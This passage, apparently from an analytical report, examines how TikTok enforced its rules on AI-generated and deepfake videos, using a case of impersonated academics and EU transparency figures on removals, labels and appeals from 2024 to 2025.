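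The university reported the videos, and TikTok replied that it had found no violation. Taylor-Robinson and his children then reported them. A couple of days later, TikTok agreed that the videos broke its guidelines but only restricted their visibility and stopped recommending them. TikTok permanently banned the account after Full Fact wrote to the company on 24 September, by which time the "thermometer leg" video had more than 365,000 views. TikTok blamed a moderation error for the delay and said that the videos had breached its impersonation and misinformation policies.

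It is unclear whether Taylor-Robinson was a public figure. TikTok's examples of a "significant public role" do not include academics, and giving evidence to a committee did not make him a celebrity. Selbie, who had run a government agency, more plausibly fits the description. Taylor-Robinson's status should not have mattered for these videos. If he was a private figure, TikTok prohibited the use of his likeness once it knew that he had not given permission, and he had told TikTok this in his report. If he was a public figure, the videos falsely showed him taking a position on a commercial product, which TikTok also prohibited.

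TikTok's intermediate decision is therefore hard to explain under the AI section, which provided for removal. TikTok's misinformation rules, however, kept some material out of the For You feed, including unproven advice on treating minor illnesses. Moderators may have assessed the menopause advice and overlooked that its supposed author had never given it.

The impersonation policy may have appealed to TikTok because it let the company ban the account at once, whereas a deepfake would ordinarily lead to a strike. TikTok relied on the same policy when Science Feedback, a fact-checking organisation, sent it accounts that featured AI-generated doctors. Most of those accounts were not openly selling anything. Where a doctor was invented, no real person's likeness was involved, but the impersonation rules also covered fake personas created to mislead others.

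## Removals under the rule and its later rewording

The most detailed public figures on how often TikTok enforced the AI section come from the reports it files twice a year under the EU's code on disinformation. The reports cover the European Economic Area (EEA), which consists of the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway. The code began in 2018 as self-regulation and on 1 July 2025 became a formal code of conduct under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms.

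TikTok compiles the removal figures itself. The European Digital Media Observatory's *Implementing the EU Code of Practice on Disinformation*, which evaluated platforms' reports for January to June 2024, concluded that no platform provided full transparency or independent verification. It rated TikTok as more structured than some other platforms in certain areas. The evaluation covered media literacy, fact-checking and access for researchers, and did not audit the removal counts.

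### How TikTok finds violations

TikTok only has to recognise that AI generated or significantly edited a video to label it. The company says in its *Report March 2026* (2026) that users cannot remove labels it adds automatically. Removing a video for what it shows is harder, because TikTok also has to judge whether a person shown looks under 18, whether a private adult gave permission or whether viewers could be misled.

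TikTok has changed its description of who makes such judgements. In its *Code of Practice on Disinformation* report for the second half of 2024, TikTok said that software helped detect possible misinformation, but that moderators "ultimately" assessed, confirmed and removed it. In the March 2026 report, it called machine learning models the "backbone" of detection and said that moderators "also play a critical role". Another passage in that report repeats the older description almost word for word, so practice may have changed less than the new wording suggests.

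Moderators can consult a database of claims that fact-checkers have already assessed, and can send new claims to the fact-checkers. Greer (2025) writes in *TikTok's Sixth Disinformation Code Transparency Report* that the number of videos fact-checkers reviewed more than doubled in the first half of 2025, to 13,000. These checks help moderators identify a fake earthquake or speech, but not decide whether a neighbour agreed to appear in a video.

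The ban on realistic-looking minors seems the most likely of the AI section's bans to count as clear-cut enough for software to enforce without human review. TikTok does not break down its removals by clause, so outsiders cannot check this.

People in the EU can also report a video as illegal. TikTok first checks it against the guidelines and may remove it worldwide if it breaks them. If it does not, a separate team considers whether it breaks national law and, if so, blocks it in that country. A deepfake blocked for breaking national law would presumably not appear among the removals under the AI section.

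### The European counts

| | July–December 2024 | January–June 2025 | July–December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Videos removed under the AI section | 51,618 | about 24,000 | 172,621 |
| Views of removed videos | 405 million | about 215 million | 516 million |
| Share removed proactively | 95.8% | 95.8% | 96.4% |
| Share removed before any view | 46.0% | 28.8% | 91.7% |
| Videos labelled as AI-generated | 9.4 million | 14.2 million | 32.7 million |

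"Proactively" means before anyone reported the video. For early 2025, Greer reports "less than 25,000" removals, a fall of 53 per cent, and a 47 per cent fall in views of removed videos. The table applies those percentages to the figures for late 2024. The shares and the label count for that period come from TikTok's *Report September 2025* (2025).

The series starts after the 2024 rule took effect, so it cannot show whether TikTok removed more under the new text than under the old one. The best baseline would be the second half of 2023, when the 2023 rule applied throughout. A count for the first half of 2024 would mix the two rules, because the rule changed on 17 May. TikTok's *Code of Practice on Disinformation* report for the first half of 2023 is little help, because its breakdown of removals by policy has no column for synthetic media.

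Percentages of removals are harder to interpret than the counts. The AI section's share more than quadrupled, from 5.7 per cent in late 2024 to 26.0 per cent in late 2025, while the number of videos little more than tripled. TikTok describes these shares as relative to "the total removals of each policy", which cannot be right, since every policy's share would then be 100 per cent. The figures fit a common total, probably everything TikTok removed under its integrity and authenticity rules. That total fell from about 906,000 videos in late 2024 to 665,000 in late 2025, which is partly why the AI section's share grew.

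### How many removed videos had an audience

In the second half of 2025, 8.3 per cent of the removed videos, or about 14,000, had at least one view before TikTok took them down. If those videos drew all 516 million views, they averaged about 36,000 each.

The same calculation gives about 28,000 removed videos with an audience in late 2024 and 17,000 in early 2025. TikTok removed more than three times as many videos in late 2025 as a year earlier, but only half as many that anyone had watched, so all of the growth was in videos with no viewers. Over the same period, the average audience of removed videos that had been watched rose from about 14,500 to 36,000.

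These averages are rough because TikTok counts videos by where they were posted and views by where the viewer is. If a German watches a fake posted in Brazil, the European totals include the view but not the video. They also leave out views of European videos by people outside Europe. In Lithuania, the late 2025 figures imply that only about 60 of the locally posted videos had any views before removal, yet Lithuanian users accounted for almost 9 million views. Many of those users were probably watching videos posted elsewhere.

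A few very popular videos can also distort the totals. France accounted for 312 million of the 405 million views of removed videos in late 2024, but only 146 million a year later. Outside France, views roughly quadrupled, from 93 million to 371 million, while the total for the whole area rose by only 28 per cent.

Some of the videos TikTok removed before anyone saw them had been online for more than a day. In late 2024, it removed 46 per cent of the videos before they had any views, but only 42 per cent within 24 hours. The gap was wider in Greece, where the figures were 28 per cent and 10 per cent. An account with no followers can post a deepfake that nobody watches, and removing it counts the same in the no-views figure as stopping a video that was about to spread.

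### Rule, detection or volume

A change in wording cannot explain the fall in early 2025, because the same text applied throughout that half-year and the one before. Rewording may have contributed to the later rise, since new guidelines took effect on 13 September 2025 and applied for about 60 per cent of that half-year. But TikTok publishes only one figure for the whole period, so the months before and after the change cannot be compared, and its report for the period lists nearly the same bans as in 2024.

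A larger volume of AI videos must have contributed to the rise in removals. The number of labelled videos more than doubled between the first and second halves of 2025, but removals rose sevenfold. In early 2025, removals had halved while labels increased by half. TikTok removed one video for every 183 it labelled in late 2024, one for every 590 or so in early 2025 and one for every 190 in late 2025. By this measure, early 2025 was the unusual period, and the record number of removals at the end of the year was close to the late 2024 level relative to labels. The ratio is not a rate of violation, since most labelled videos were within the rules and many of the removed videos may never have had a label.

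Better labelling might explain part of the dip in removals. Greer discusses the two trends under the heading "clearer labels, fewer takedowns" and credits wider use of Content Credentials and a visible watermark with making labels more consistent. If TikTok had been removing many videos for lacking a label, more labels would mean fewer removals. Greer does not say this happened, and TikTok does not publish how many videos it removed for that reason.

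A change in detection is the most likely main cause of the rise in removals in late 2025. The share of videos removed before any view rose from 29 to 92 per cent, which is hard to explain by a higher volume of videos alone. TikTok did not step up moderation equally across all its rules, since removals for misinformation were only about 5 per cent higher than a year earlier.

Bulk posting may be another factor, judging by the figures from small countries. TikTok removed no videos under the AI section from Liechtenstein in the first half of 2025 and 484 in the second, all before anyone had viewed them. It removed 1,620 from Luxembourg, which has fewer than 700,000 inhabitants, and 1,659 from Portugal, which has more than ten million. TikTok does not explain the numbers, but ordinary users are unlikely to have produced this pattern. It could come from networks of automated accounts that disguise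 their location, or from an error in how TikTok assigns videos to countries.

TikTok may also have changed what it counted. The tables in its reports for late 2024 and early 2025 still used the 2023 name, "Synthetic and Manipulated Media" or "Synthetic Media". The March 2026 report was the first of the three to use the new name in its tables. TikTok mentions no change of method for these removals, so it may have changed only the name. If it also changed what the category covers, some of the increase would come from reclassification.

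### Who added the labels

Of the 14.2 million labels in early 2025, creators added more than 8.7 million and TikTok added about 5.5 million automatically, according to Greer. The March 2026 report does not give the same breakdown, but it separately lists 22.5 million videos tagged "AI-generated", the wording TikTok uses for its automatic label. The label for creators' disclosures reads "Creator labelled as AI-generated". If the 22.5 million covers only automatic labels, they quadrupled in six months, while creators' labels rose by less than a fifth, to about 10.2 million.

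TikTok would then have overtaken its users as the main source of labels. The automatic count includes material made with TikTok's own AI effects, so it is consistent with the outside tests in which TikTok missed most AI videos from other companies' tools. In the report for late 2024, TikTok declined to sign the code's commitment to give users tools for checking where content came from, at a time when "the underlying technology remains unproven". In announcing that report, Greer presented TikTok's adoption of Content Credentials as an industry first.

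### What the counts leave out

None of these figures measures how many violations TikTok missed. TikTok calculates the proactive share only from videos it removed. In late 2025, it removed about 166,000 before anyone reported them and about 6,000 afterwards. If another million violations had stayed online, the share would still be 96.4 per cent. Rejecting valid reports, as TikTok seems to have done in Maldita.es's test of the rule on minors, can raise the share, because the reported videos stay online and are not counted.

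TikTok reports that fewer than one in 10,000 views in the EEA were of harmful misinformation. This figure too covers only content that TikTok "identified and removed", so it does not measure prevalence. To estimate what TikTok missed, researchers would need people to check a random sample of videos, ideally weighted by views, against the rules. They would also need information that the videos do not contain, such as whether a private adult had consented.

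The counts also include videos that TikTok removed by mistake. In the first half of 2025, users appealed 2,378 removals under the AI section, and TikTok reversed 1,869 of them, or 78.6 per cent. The rate for misinformation was 66.8 per cent. People with a good case are more likely to appeal, so these rates probably overstate the share of all removals that were wrong. The reversals under the AI section equal nearly 8 per cent of the videos removed in that period, which is a rough minimum for the error rate if most of the appeals concerned recent removals. Among countries with more than 100 appeals, the success rate ranged from 49 per cent in Romania to 94 per cent in France.

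### The September 2025 wording

TikTok replaced the 2024 guidelines on 13 September 2025. In the summary of the AI section, it stopped naming fake authoritative sources, fake crisis events and false portrayals of public figures, and instead prohibited content that is "misleading about matters of public importance or harmful to individuals".

The new phrase is broader than the old summary in some respects. It clearly covers a doctored photograph of the crowd at a candidate's rally, which the 2024 list probably did not, so TikTok restored some of the coverage it lost by dropping the 2023 clause on misleading edits. The phrase also clearly covers a fake senator discussing a war and a fake union condemning a candidate.

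Commentators noted that the summary no longer mentioned endorsements, and some fake commercial endorsements are hard to fit under the remaining wording. A false political endorsement concerns a matter of public importance, but an AI-generated video of a film star recommending a face cream does not. A moderator would therefore have to find harm to an individual, either the star whose face was used or the customers who bought the cream. That argument is reasonable, but the 2024 text did not require it.

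The summary left out endorsements, but they may still have been banned, since TikTok's summaries had omitted banned cases before. In the March 2026 report, TikTok still lists misleading media that falsely shows a public figure taking a position on a commercial product or being politically endorsed, and says its policy prohibits false portrayals of public figures "making an endorsement".

The report's reliability is debatable because TikTok reuses text from one report to the next. The March 2026 report covers the second half of 2025 but gives the misinformation share of views for the first half, and it describes a campaign for the French elections of June 2024 as though it were recent. It also suggests disclosing AI content with words such as "synthetic" and "not real", which date from the 2023 rule. The list of bans could also be old text. But TikTok had edited that list since the report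 for late 2024, adding "the likeness of young people" to the item on minors and leaving the items on public figures unchanged. It is more likely that TikTok shortened its summary and kept the ban.

TikTok reorganised its advertising rules at about the same time. Until mid-2025, "Synthetic and Manipulated Media" was one of five categories in its policies on misinformation in advertisements. In August 2025, TikTok replaced these with categories for health, environment and climate, public safety and trust, elections, and other misinformation. Both changes put less emphasis on how a fake was made and more on its subject. TikTok removed 2,209 advertisements under the new categories in the second half of 2025, but it does not say how many used AI.

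TikTok has since replaced the 2025 guidelines with another version, which it announced for 24 September 2026. That version is the one to check for whether a video is allowed today, because neither the 2025 summary nor the March 2026 report is a reliable guide to the current rule.
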